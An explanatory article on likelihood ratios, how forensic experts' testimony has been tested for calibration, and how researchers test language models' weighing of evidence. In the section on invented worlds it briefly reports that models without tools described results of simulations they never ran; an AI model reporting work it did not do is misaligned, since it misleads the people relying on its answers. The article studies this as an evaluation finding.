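# Testing whether language models weigh evidence as calibrated likelihood ratios

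## What a likelihood ratio is, and what it means for one to be calibrated

A likelihood ratio (LR) measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Forensic scientists use LRs to report the strength of evidence from comparisons of DNA, shoe marks or voices, and ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the international standard for interpreting such findings, lists them among the types of opinion an expert can give. Since about 2004, researchers, many of them in automatic speaker recognition, have developed ways to check whether reported LRs are right.

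Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do a similar job when someone gives them clues, such as symptoms or bank records, and asks whether they probably indicate a disease or fraud. A model can pick the right answer most of the time and still treat a weak clue as a strong one. A doctor or investigator who relies on its numbers then makes the same mistake, and the usual accuracy tests don't detect it.

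### From prior odds to posterior odds

Suppose a burglar leaves part of a shoe mark on a windowsill, and the sole of a suspect's shoe matches it. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the suspect's shoe made the mark, and H₂ the hypothesis that another shoe did. An examiner judges that a match was certain under H₁. About 1 in 100 other shoes would also match, so the probability of a match under H₂ is 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01, or 100.

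Bayes' rule shows what to do with this number. Writing E for the match, the rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence:

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / P(E)

P(H₂ | E) = P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E), the overall probability of a match, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

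In words, posterior odds equal the LR times the prior odds. Prior odds are the odds of H₁ against H₂ before accounting for the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

If the prior odds from the rest of the case are 1 to 1,000, the match raises them to 100 × 1/1,000, which is 1 to 10. That is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Counting shoes gives the same answer. Of 1,001 shoes that might have made the mark, the one that did make it matches, and so do about 10 of the other 1,000, so the suspect's shoe is one of about 11 that match.

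A prosecutor might argue instead that only 1 shoe in 100 would match by chance, so there is only a 1% chance that another shoe made the mark. The true figure here is 91%. The prosecutor has mistaken the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes the error as reading the LR as the posterior odds, which is correct only when the prior odds are 1.

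Cuellar's example comes from a real murder case with altered details. Police found a zip pull in the defendant's backyard that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket, and a witness said that a manufacturer had made 5 million such zips for the state. Cuellar guesses that there were 500 million pulls of other kinds, which gives an LR of 101. But the prior odds that this pull came from the jacket are 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 5 million. The posterior odds depend only on the number of matching pulls, because a bigger guess for the other kinds raises the LR and lowers the prior odds in the same proportion.

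### Why there must be two hypotheses

The LR in the zip case depended on the guess, and real experts face the same difficulty. In *R v T*, an English murder appeal decided in 2010, a footwear examiner had compared marks at the scene with the defendant's Nike trainers. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) sets out the calculation. In the laboratory's own records, 20% of shoes had the same sole pattern, so the pattern alone gave an LR of 1/0.2 = 5. Ratios for size, wear and damage brought the total to roughly 100. Under cross-examination, however, the examiner said that about 786,000 pairs with that sole had been distributed over a decade, and that some 300 million pairs of sports shoes had been sold in the country in seven years. Taken at face value, and ignoring the mismatch in years, those figures give an LR of nearly 400 for the pattern alone.

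The arithmetic is correct both times, but "some other shoe" means something different in each calculation. The laboratory's records cover shoes that police send in for examination, while the sales figures cover sports shoes that the public buys. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. It objected that the expert's report had omitted the calculation, and it thought the footwear data were too poor to support one.

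The strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends on the alternative it is compared with. The Isaac Newton Institute's guidance on quantitative evidence illustrates this with a shoeprint that could have come from "Fred's shoe" or "Jane's shoe". If Fred and Jane own identical new shoes, a match has an LR of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however rare the design. The evidence was similar in the case of Barry George, who was convicted of shooting the broadcaster Jill Dando. It emerged on appeal that the particle of gunshot residue in George's pocket was as likely to be there if he had not fired the gun as if he had.

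The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, tells experts to work with pairs of mutually exclusive propositions, typically one from each side. It warns that a meaningful evaluation may be impossible if a suspect offers no account.

### What the expert reports and what the court decides

A footwear examiner can estimate the LR from knowledge of shoes, but the prior odds depend on everything else in the case, including alibis, witnesses and the number of people who could have committed the crime. Good (1985) points out in *Weight of Evidence* that the initial probability of guilt is much smaller for a random person in the world than for someone known to live in the village where the crime happened. The examiner has no special competence to choose between those starting points. The Forensic Science Regulator therefore leaves the wider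 question to the judge or jury, and gives experts a standard paragraph for their reports warning that support for a proposition does not by itself make it more likely than its rival.

Another reason to keep the expert away from the verdict is that it depends on judgments that belong to the law. Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, describe an idealised court that convicts when the posterior odds of guilt exceed a threshold, which is how many times worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. The threshold and the prior odds are both matters for the law, so the scientist supplies only the LR. They mention a threshold of 10,000, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes suggested. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a court using that threshold would need a combined LR of more than 10 million.

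Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, dispute this division of labour and regard an expert's LR as a personal interpretation. In later work, which Cuellar cites, they argue that Bayesian reasoning does not justify a juror in replacing their own LR with someone else's. They would rather have experts supply the information that decision-makers need to form their own LRs. The objection is serious when the expert's LR rests only on judgement. It is much weaker when the person or system that produced the LR has a record on cases with known answers. Calibration is a property of that record, and the juror can use the record to see how often a reported LR of 100 occurred under each hypothesis.

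### Weight of evidence

Long calculations are easier with the logarithm of the LR, which Good calls the weight of evidence. Multiplication becomes addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Good requires that the weight of evidence depend only on the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and that the final probability depend only on the weight and the initial probability. The weight must then be a function of the LR. If weights must also add up, as they do on a pair of scales, the weight must be the logarithm of the LR.

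The ban and the deciban come from wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where Good worked with Alan Turing. A ban is a tenfold change in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. An LR of 2 is about 3 decibans, and an LR of 100 is 20. In the burglary example, the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are −30 decibans. The match adds 20, which gives −10 decibans, or odds of 1 to 10.

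Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that a six comes up one time in three. Each six has an LR of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of loading, and any other face has an LR of (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5. An observer therefore adds 3 decibans to the total for loading after every six and subtracts about 1 after every other throw. Addition works here because the throws are independent whether the die is fair or loaded. Clues about a crime or an illness often overlap, so the weight of each new clue has to allow for the ones already counted.

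### Calibration

An assessor, whether a person or a model, is calibrated if a reported LR of x occurs x times as often when the first hypothesis is true as when the second is. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 shoe comparisons in which the suspect's shoe made the mark and 10,000 in which it did not. An examiner reports "LR 100" in 50 of the 1,000, a rate of 5%. If the examiner is calibrated, the same report should appear at a hundredth of that rate in the other group, or in about 5 of the 10,000 cases. If it appears in 50 of them, the rates differ only by a factor of 10, so the examiner's report of "LR 100" has an actual LR of 10.

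van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, compress the condition into a slogan, "the LR of the LR is the LR". In symbols, with r for the reported value:

r = P(r | H₁) / P(r | H₂)

This equation always holds when the two probabilities on the right come from the assessor's own theory of the evidence. Testing calibration means estimating those probabilities from counts in an independent set of cases and checking whether the equation still holds.

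Over all the cases where H₂ is true, a calibrated assessor's LRs must average exactly 1. Turing found the same rule at Bletchley, that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. For example, if the die is fair, the average LR for loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Most throws count mildly against the false hypothesis and a few count more heavily for it, so strong misleading evidence does turn up occasionally even when nobody has made a mistake. But it must be rare, because a non-negative quantity that averages 1 can reach 100 at most one time in a hundred. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses this bound to control false alarms. An examiner who reports LRs of 100 or more in 3% of a large set of cases where H₂ is true is overstating the evidence.

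### Discrimination and coherence

A perfectly calibrated assessor can still be poor at discrimination, which means separating cases where the first hypothesis is true from cases where the second is. For example, an examiner who answers "LR 1" to everything is perfectly calibrated but useless. Morrison (2024), in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, plots four imaginary systems that are all perfectly calibrated. The typical LR for two samples from the same source is about 1.6 in the weakest system and about 3,000 in the strongest. Cllr, a penalty for misleading LRs on which 0 is perfect, falls from 0.85 for the weakest to 0.09 for the strongest.

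Language models can have the opposite problem, telling true hypotheses from false ones reasonably well but giving them the wrong probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of results from published biology studies and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% to every question.

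Coherence concerns only whether an assessor's probabilities agree with one another. One way to check it is to compare the assessor's stated LR with their implied LR, which are equal if the assessor is coherent. The assessor either gives the stated LR directly or gives two conditional probabilities whose ratio is the stated LR. The implied LR is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, calculated from the probabilities the assessor gives before and after seeing the evidence. Good recommended a similar check to people weighing legal evidence. He suggested splitting the evidence into pieces, judging it in more than one way, and seeing whether the answers match.

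LRs can be coherent without being calibrated. For example, an examiner might believe that only 1 shoe in 10,000 has the sole pattern from the burglary, when the true figure is 1 in 100. The examiner states an LR of 10,000 and raises the odds from 1:1,000 to 10:1. The stated LR matches the one implied by the change in odds, but both are a hundred times too large.

Now suppose an examiner's stated LRs of 100 hold up when researchers check them against known cases. When asked for probabilities before and after seeing the evidence, the examiner moves from odds of 1:1,000 to 1:1 in one case, and from 1:1,000 to 1:100 in the next. The implied LRs are 1,000 and 10. On a logarithmic scale they average 100, so the examiner is calibrated on average, but anyone who acts on a single answer will be using an LR that is ten times too high or too low.

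Trained models show milder versions of this. Igoe and colleagues fine-tuned several variants of an open model, Qwen3, on their biology task. Of the variants they trained, the one with the most accurate forecasts was also the most affected by the order in which it received the same results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for reading a model's outputs as posterior probabilities. That seems right for single answers, since an incoherent model gives two LRs and no reason to prefer either. Coherence is also easier to test than calibration, because only calibration requires cases with known answers.

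### How this differs from the usual calibration test

Researchers who call a language model calibrated usually mean that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is useful, but that confidence depends on both the strength of the evidence and the prior odds. In the shoe comparisons above, "LR 100" appeared in 50 cases where H₁ was true and 5 where it was not, so H₁ was true in 91% of them. With a million H₂ cases instead of 10,000, the same examiner would report "LR 100" in about 500 cases where H₁ was false, and H₁ would be true in only 9% of all the cases with that report. The examiner's LRs are equally well calibrated in both collections, but a model that had learned to give 91% confidence would be calibrated in the first and badly overconfident in the second.

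A model can also pass a calibration test while ignoring the evidence, by always giving the overall share of true hypotheses as its probability. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) therefore reports expected calibration error, the common summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy, alongside measures that reward discrimination. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, note that most calibration work holds the input fixed and doesn't examine how confidence should change with the evidence. Their method does, but its target is still the probability that the model's answer is correct.

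Igoe and colleagues come closer to the forensic definition. They take the change in a model's log odds after each new result, which is the weight the model gave that result, and compare it with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true. They summarise the comparison as a slope, where 1 means that the updates are the right size on average and a value below 1 means that they are too large. Every model they tested had a slope below 1. Qwen3, without fine-tuning or step-by-step reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied the odds by 100, the evidence justified a factor of about 1.8. The best fine-tuned variant reached 0.89, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between the two.

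## How expert witnesses have been tested, and how they went wrong

Most forensic examiners do not report likelihood ratios. A fingerprint examiner in the United States typically tells the court "identification", "inconclusive" or "exclusion" and leaves it to decide how much weight to give that word. Researchers can still apply the calibration test by counting how often examiners use each word when two samples share a source and how often they use it when the samples don't. The ratio of those two rates is the likelihood ratio for that word.

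### How a black-box study works

Researchers begin with samples whose origin they know. For firearms, they fire bullets from a collection of guns and record which gun fired each one. They then send pairs of bullets to many working examiners, without the answers, and collect their conclusions. This is called a black-box study because the researchers look only at the samples and the conclusions, not at the examiners' reasoning.

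The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued in a 2016 report to President Obama that researchers have to test some methods as a whole. An objective method consists of defined steps, and researchers can measure the accuracy of each one. But there are no such steps to check when an examiner decides by eye that two patterns are similar enough. The same reasoning applies to a language model, whose written explanation may not describe how it arrived at its number.

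The test problems must resemble real cases, and each must be independent of the others. Many firearms studies lacked this independence because they gave examiners a batch of bullets and a batch of guns, with the right gun always present. An examiner could then pick the closest gun or work by elimination. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) found that studies with this "closed-set" design had underestimated the rates of false identifications and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. A test of a language model would have the same flaw if the culprit were always among the listed suspects.

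### From counts to likelihood ratios

Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, converted the published results of several black-box studies into likelihood ratios. The worked example uses bullet comparisons that L. Scott Chumbley and colleagues collected from firearm examiners. The examiners reported an identification for 1,076 of 1,429 matching pairs and 20 of 2,891 non-matching pairs.

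P(identification | same gun) = 1,076 / 1,429 ≈ 0.753

P(identification | different gun) = 20 / 2,891 ≈ 0.0069

LR = 0.753 / 0.0069 ≈ 109

Almost all the room for improvement is in reducing false identifications. If the examiners had identified every matching pair, the LR would have risen only to about 145, whereas halving the 20 false identifications would have doubled it.

Ypma made the same calculation for five other kinds of comparison:

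| Evidence | LR for an identification | LR for an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 376 | 1/11 |
| Footwear | 113 | 1/7 |
| Bullets | 109 | 1/12 |
| Cartridge cases | 81 | 1/28 |
| Handwriting | 17 | 1/28 |
| Bloodstain patterns | 6 | 1/4 |

(For bloodstains, the examiner identifies the type of pattern and not a person or object.)

Some of the finer grades on examiners' scales add little information. When handwriting examiners say that a person "probably" did not write a sample, the LR is 1/22, and when they say that the person did not write it, the LR is 1/28. In footwear, a "high association" has an LR of 13, but a plain "association" has an LR of about 1. On these figures, a court should not count a plain "association" between a shoe and a print against the defendant, though it would naturally do so.

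Ypma calls the numbers "ballpark" figures. Several of the studies deliberately used different-source pairs that were hard to tell apart, which lowers the LR. If a study used only the hardest 1% of different-source pairs, and examiners would have made no mistakes on the rest, the LR across all pairs would be 100 times higher, or 37,600 for fingerprints. But easy pairs are the wrong comparison when police find a suspect by searching a large database for the most similar print, because an innocent suspect's print will then be hard to tell apart from the true source's.

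The studies also left out the review by a second expert that is common in casework. This review should catch some false identifications, but fewer if the two experts tend to make the same mistakes.

There is also the question of how much data an LR needs. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, work through the case of Alice, an imaginary juror who assumes only that a fingerprint examiner has some ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones. On that assumption alone, an identification has an LR of 4 for her. She then sees results from the same fingerprint study that Ypma used, restricted to prints that examiners had rated good enough to identify:

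| True origin | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 |
| Different fingers | 6 | 455 | 3,622 |

The raw ratio for an identification is 418, and Alice's LR rises to 358. Hers is lower because the raw ratio is based on only six false identifications, and she allows for the chance that the true rate of such errors is higher. In simulations, her LRs for the other two answers settle after about 500 comparisons, while her LR for an identification is still rising after 5,000. Checking a large LR takes many cases, so a test with 100 non-matching cases cannot show that an LR of 10,000 is right, even if the assessor makes no mistakes.

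### How strong people take an identification to be

Busey and Klutzke (2022), in *Calibrating the perceived strength of evidence of forensic testimony statements*, asked 126 fingerprint examiners and 188 members of the public to place 20 statements on a line running from the most support imaginable for a common source to the most imaginable for different sources. They discarded the answers of 62 people, most of them paid online participants, who had rushed or put statements in an impossible order.

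Both groups placed "Identification" above "Random Match Probability with 1 in 100,000". If the true source is certain to match, that probability corresponds to an LR of 100,000. The placement implies that people take an identification to be even stronger evidence than that, though nobody in the experiment named this figure. Busey and Klutzke estimate that error rates support an LR of around 1,000. Ypma's figure of 376 is lower, partly because examiners fail to identify many of the prints that match.

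The gap matters in a case with little other evidence. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, an LR of 376 gives a probability of about 27% that the suspect left the print, while an LR of 100,000 gives 99%.

Part of the gap may come from people misjudging the numbers rather than the words. Before the exclusions, 47 of the 143 online participants and 10 of the examiners put the three random match probabilities in the wrong order. Ypma suspects that people undervalue numerical LRs, and points out that an LR of 1,000 raises a probability of 10% to 99%, although forensic scientists call it only "moderately strong". Softer wording might not help either, because the public treated "Extremely Strong Support for Common Source" as equal to "Identification", while examiners placed it well below.

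Busey and Klutzke use "calibration" to mean agreement about what a phrase means. Morrison (2022), in *A response to Busey & Klutzke (2022)*, uses the statistical sense and describes how to make an examiner's LRs calibrated. The examiner judges many pairs of known origin, a statistician fits a model to the responses, and the model converts the examiner's later responses into LRs. Morrison prefers methods that start from measurements, but the procedure also works on an examiner's unaided judgement.

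### What an "inconclusive" answer is worth

The error rate calculated from a black-box study can depend heavily on how the analyst treats inconclusive answers. In the bullet study, the 20 false identifications are 0.7% of all the non-matching pairs. If the analyst counts only identifications and eliminations, 981 non-matching pairs remain and the rate is 2%. If the analyst counts each inconclusive answer as a mistake, because the correct answer was "different gun", the rate is 65%.

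Each choice can be defended. A damaged bullet may carry too little information for anyone to judge, and "inconclusive" is then the right answer. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every difficult pair would never be wrong, and would look better in a test than in a courtroom, where there is pressure to commit to an answer. Ypma argues that no single treatment is correct, and that LRs make the choice unnecessary because "inconclusive" is another answer an examiner can give and has an LR like any other.

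The LR of an inconclusive answer is often well below 1. The firearm examiners could give three grades of inconclusive answer, with LRs of about 1, 1/3 and 1/10. The last is almost as strong as an outright elimination, which had an LR of 1/12. In an earlier study of cartridge cases, which Lund and Iyer analyse, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 11 of 1,090 matching pairs and 735 of 2,180 non-matching pairs. That gives an LR of about 1/33, so a juror who ignores an inconclusive result may be ignoring good evidence for the defence.

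This calculation merges the three grades. It also leaves out laboratory policies that restrict when an examiner may report an elimination, which could push examiners towards "inconclusive" when they believe that the guns differ. The LR of the answer is therefore specific to the examiners tested and the rules they worked under. Evaluators should likewise count how often a language model replies "there is not enough information" under each hypothesis before they treat that reply as neutral.

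### The FBI's review of hair testimony

For decades, hair examiners at the FBI testified without any such counts. An examiner would use a microscope to compare a hair from the crime scene with about 50 from the suspect, looking at more than 20 characteristics. Nobody knew how often hairs from two different people would look alike, and without that figure an LR has no denominator. Examiners could properly say only that the suspect "could be" the source. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) points out that this does not tell a jury whether 10 other people could be the source or 10 million.

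Many examiners went further. In 2012, after courts had exonerated three men whose convictions rested partly on FBI hair testimony, the bureau and the Justice Department began a review with two outside groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The reviewers looked for three kinds of statement that went beyond the science:

- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
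- The examiner gave a probability, or described a chance match as rare, without valid data.
- The examiner cited the number of hairs examined over the years, and how few had been indistinguishable, as proof that the match was right.

The joint announcement, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), reported such statements in 257 of the 268 trials where examiners had given evidence against a defendant, or 96%. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made them in testimony or written reports. Of 35 defendants sentenced to death, 33 had faced erroneous testimony, and nine of the 35 had been executed.

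By 2018 the count was 450 of 484 transcripts (93%) but only 856 of 1,729 written reports (50%). Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that pressure to convict led examiners to say things at trial that they had not put in writing. The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the reviewers turned to written reports when they had no transcript, so the two percentages come largely from different cases. The FBI has never published the transcripts or a full account of how the reviewers classified them.

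An "error" in this review is an overstatement, so the hair may still have come from the defendant. A 2002 FBI study is a better guide to wrong matches. In that study, DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs that examiners had matched under the microscope came from different people. The posterior odds after a match were therefore about 8 to 1, but the LR depends on what share of the submitted hairs really came from the suspect. If half did, the LR of a match was about 8, and if only a tenth did, it was about 73.

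Careful wording did not prevent wrongful convictions. Cole and colleagues examined exonerations in which hair evidence had helped to convict, and found that state and local examiners had stayed within the FBI's limits in 61% of them, using phrases such as "consistent with". Testimony can therefore pass a check on its wording and still contribute to a false conviction, so checking a language model's wording would not be enough either. Because the sample included only exonerations, it cannot be used to estimate how often such phrases mislead juries.

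### PCAST's verdicts and its critics

In its 2016 report, PCAST examined which methods of comparison had passed an adequate test. It accepted fingerprint comparison and DNA analysis of samples from one person or of simple mixtures. For complex DNA mixtures, the evidence covered only a limited range of samples. Firearms analysis had one properly designed study, and PCAST wanted at least one more. It found no studies that established the validity of bite mark comparison, microscopic hair comparison or matching a print to one particular shoe.

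Even its approval of fingerprints came with a warning that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, according to an FBI study, or 1 in 18, according to another laboratory's. Both figures, quoted in the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*, are upper estimates that allow for chance in the results.

The Justice Department immediately objected that PCAST had overlooked numerous relevant studies. PCAST invited anyone to supply them, received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, and did not change its conclusions. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies. Other forensic organisations argued that training, certification and long experience could also establish a method's validity. PCAST replied that these help an examiner apply a valid method properly but cannot show that the method is valid. Examiners rarely learn the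 true answer in casework, so years of practice may make them more confident without correcting their errors.

Other criticisms are stronger. A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that a demand for black-box studies would take money from research into how examiners reach their conclusions, research that could eventually replace their judgement with measurement. PCAST agreed that this research should take priority once a method had passed its black-box tests. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objected that the studies left out the second review that accredited laboratories use, and that they measured the participating analysts rather than the discipline. The first objection is fair, and Ypma makes it too, but the remedy is a study that includes the review. The second is weaker than it seems, because a subjective method consists mostly of the analyst's judgement. It is still a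 good reason to test many analysts and to be cautious about applying their average result to any one of them.

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. The bullet, footwear and handwriting figures in Ypma's table all come from studies published in 2021 or 2022.

### Whether experts can estimate the numbers

Black-box studies test an examiner's conclusions, but an examiner who reports a numerical LR from experience must also judge how common a feature is among people who are not the source. Martire, Growns and Navarro (2018), in *What do the experts know?*, tested this skill in handwriting examiners. A government-funded project had measured what percentage of American adults use certain features, such as a printed "z" made in two strokes. Shortly before the results were released, the researchers obtained them and asked 18 practising examiners and 77 untrained people to estimate the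 percentages for 60 features.

The examiners were off by 21 percentage points on average, and the novices by 26. American examiners were the most accurate group, at 20 points, and even the most accurate individual in the study was off by 18.5.

Errors of this size matter most when a feature is rare. Suppose the true writer always uses the feature. If half the population uses it too, its LR is 2, and an examiner who estimates 70% will report about 1.4. If only 1% of the population uses it, the LR is 100, and an examiner who estimates 21% will report about 5. The study tested only frequency estimates, so it does not show how far off the examiners' complete LRs would be. Martire and colleagues still advise caution before courts accept LRs based on experience.

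They also separated two sources of error. Some participants were consistently too high or too low, or gave middling answers to almost everything. Others were right on average, but their individual estimates were scattered. One of them was well calibrated overall but estimated 100% for a feature that 1% of writers use. Combining the experts' estimates helps with scatter, and the average of all of them missed by 16.8 points and the median by 16.1. A statistical model that also corrected for each person's bias reduced the error to 14.9 points, mainly by moving the estimates for very rare and very common features closer to 0 and 100.

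Earlier research had found handwriting examiners very accurate at deciding who wrote a sample. Someone can evidently be skilled at reaching the right conclusion without having a good sense of the numbers, so the two abilities need separate tests.

### Failures to look for in any assessor

The record of expert testimony suggests six things to check in a person or a model that weighs evidence:

- Overstatement. The assessor's LRs are further from 1 than its results on known cases support. This can happen in words as well as numbers, as it did with hair.
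- Claims of zero error. PCAST found that examiners had called their conclusions "100 percent certain" or their error rate "essentially zero". Even a perfect score on 300 non-matching cases shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 1%.
- Categorical conclusions. An examiner who reports an "identification" answers a question that belongs to the court, and uses one word for both overwhelming and borderline matches.
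- Transposed probabilities. The assessor commits the prosecutor's fallacy.
- Double counting. The assessor multiplies the LRs of clues that overlap, or treats related events as independent, as an expert did with two infant deaths at the English murder trial of Sally Clark.
- Sensitivity to context. Information with no bearing on the comparison changes the result. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, FBI examiners matched a print to the wrong man, and an international committee concluded that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake.

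## Choosing test cases and asking the model for a likelihood ratio

Researchers can run a black-box study on a language model much as they would on a firearm examiner, giving it written cases instead of bullets. They can check a single LR if they know how probable the clue is under both hypotheses, but they need many cases if they know only which hypothesis was true in each.

They also have to get a number out of the model, and the form of the question greatly affects the result. Some forms produce likelihood ratios that are infinite or favor the wrong hypothesis.

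### Invented worlds with disclosed probabilities

The most exact test uses an invented world. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes one called ProteinWorld, which has eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments. A program randomly draws the probabilities that connect them, and a language model makes up the names. The prompt contains all the probabilities, the prior and the results so far, and the tested model has to give the posterior. The correct LR for each result can be calculated from the prompt, and the model cannot have seen it during training because the world is new.

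Recent open models did poorly when they had to answer immediately. They often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. When they could reason step by step first, they came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version of the world that requires simulation, models without tools reported the results of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answers once it could run Python code.

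*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that list past cases, each with some features and an outcome, and asks the model to estimate the probability of the outcome in a new case. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes with at most one feature when they reasoned before answering. Mistakes appeared with three features and grew with five.

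Some of those mistakes may have come from the test. The researchers had assumed that only the number of features mattered, but they didn't include this assumption in the prompt. When they recalculated the answers from the frequency of each combination of features, the models did better. An invented case has an exact answer only if the prompt includes every assumption used to calculate it.

These tests check whether a model can calculate with probabilities it is given, but in casework nobody supplies those probabilities. A model that solves ProteinWorld perfectly may still misjudge how common a shoe sole pattern is, just as practising handwriting examiners misjudged how many people write a "z" in two strokes.

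### Real clues with published frequencies

Medical tests are among the best-documented real clues. Researchers publish a test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without it who test negative. As *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) sets out, the LRs follow directly:

LR of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

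LR of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 4.5 for a positive result and 1/8 for a negative result. An evaluator can name the test in the prompt without giving any of these figures, then compare the model's LRs with the calculated ones.

If nobody has published the frequencies, researchers can count them in patient records. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does this for heart disease. It takes its reference probabilities from combinations of findings that at least 100 patients share, and its prompts put the findings into plain phrases such as "QRS duration is prolonged". A hundred patients are enough for a rough estimate when about half of them have the disease, but too few for a rare clue. If one healthy patient in a hundred shows the clue, finding a second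 would halve the clue's LR.

A model may have memorised published figures, but this helps it less than one might expect. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a scoring rule for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The rule gives points for each finding, such as 1 for an age over 65 and 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more, and uses the total to class a patient's probability of embolism as low, intermediate or high. Without naming the rule, the researchers asked the model 20 times to weight the findings, and it gave the published points every time.

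They then asked it to classify all 384 possible patients. It agreed with the rule on 42% of them when the prompt marked each finding as present or absent, and on 63% when the prompt listed only the findings that were present. Nobody had told it to use the rule, so disagreement alone isn't a mistake. But when the model showed its reasoning, it usually named a Geneva score. Under the present-or-absent wording, only 53% of the totals it gave for that score were correct, a problem an evaluator would have missed by asking only for the weights.

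Repeating the same prompt also changed the classification of about a quarter of the patients, so a single answer is a poor guide to what a model will report on other runs.

### Cases where only the outcome is known

For most real evidence, researchers have no frequencies to look up and know only how the case turned out. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) used the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had determined from the charts which patients had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure.

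Such records can show whether a model's LRs are calibrated, but even 660 patients are not many for this purpose. About 43% of them had sepsis, which leaves some 376 without it. If a calibrated model gave half the sepsis patients an LR of 20, it would give the same LR to only 1 in 40 of the patients without sepsis, or about nine people. If the LR were 200, the expected number would be about one.

Cases of this kind are still the closest to real use, and the other two kinds can't replace them. A sensible order is to start with invented worlds, which are easy to make and show whether the model can do the arithmetic, then move to clues with known frequencies, and finish with the large collection of real cases.

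### Stating the hypotheses and the population

A prompt has to give the model both hypotheses and specify the population the alternative refers to. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), the likelihood ratio for a disputed text is its similarity to the suspect's writing divided by its typicality in the relevant population. An odd spelling might be rare among adults but common among schoolchildren, so a model asked only whether "someone else" wrote the text has to guess which group to use.

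*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) uses a question that leaves little room for guessing. A man and a woman work at the same hospital in the United States, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The two hypotheses are that the man is the doctor and that the woman is, and their probabilities must sum to 100%. The clue is that one of the two recently performed surgery. The researchers ask what percentage of US doctors of that person's sex perform surgery, and what percentage of US nurses of that sex do.

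The phrase "perform surgery" could include assisting at operations, as nurses do, so an evaluator who wants to compare answers with a reference figure would have to define it.

### Leakage and realistic conditions

If a model already knows how a case ended, its LRs will favour the true hypothesis regardless of how much the clue supports it. Famous trials and old diagnostic puzzles from medical journals are therefore poor test cases.

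One solution is to use events that happened after the model's training data end. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests forecasting systems on 400 questions about such events. The systems can search the web, which could also leak answers, so Murphy restricts searches by date, cuts off data feeds at the forecast date, blocks sites that would reveal the answer, and has a language model screen the remaining results. A second model still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results that passed. Murphy also warns that the training cutoffs developers advertise don't guarantee that a model has seen no later data.

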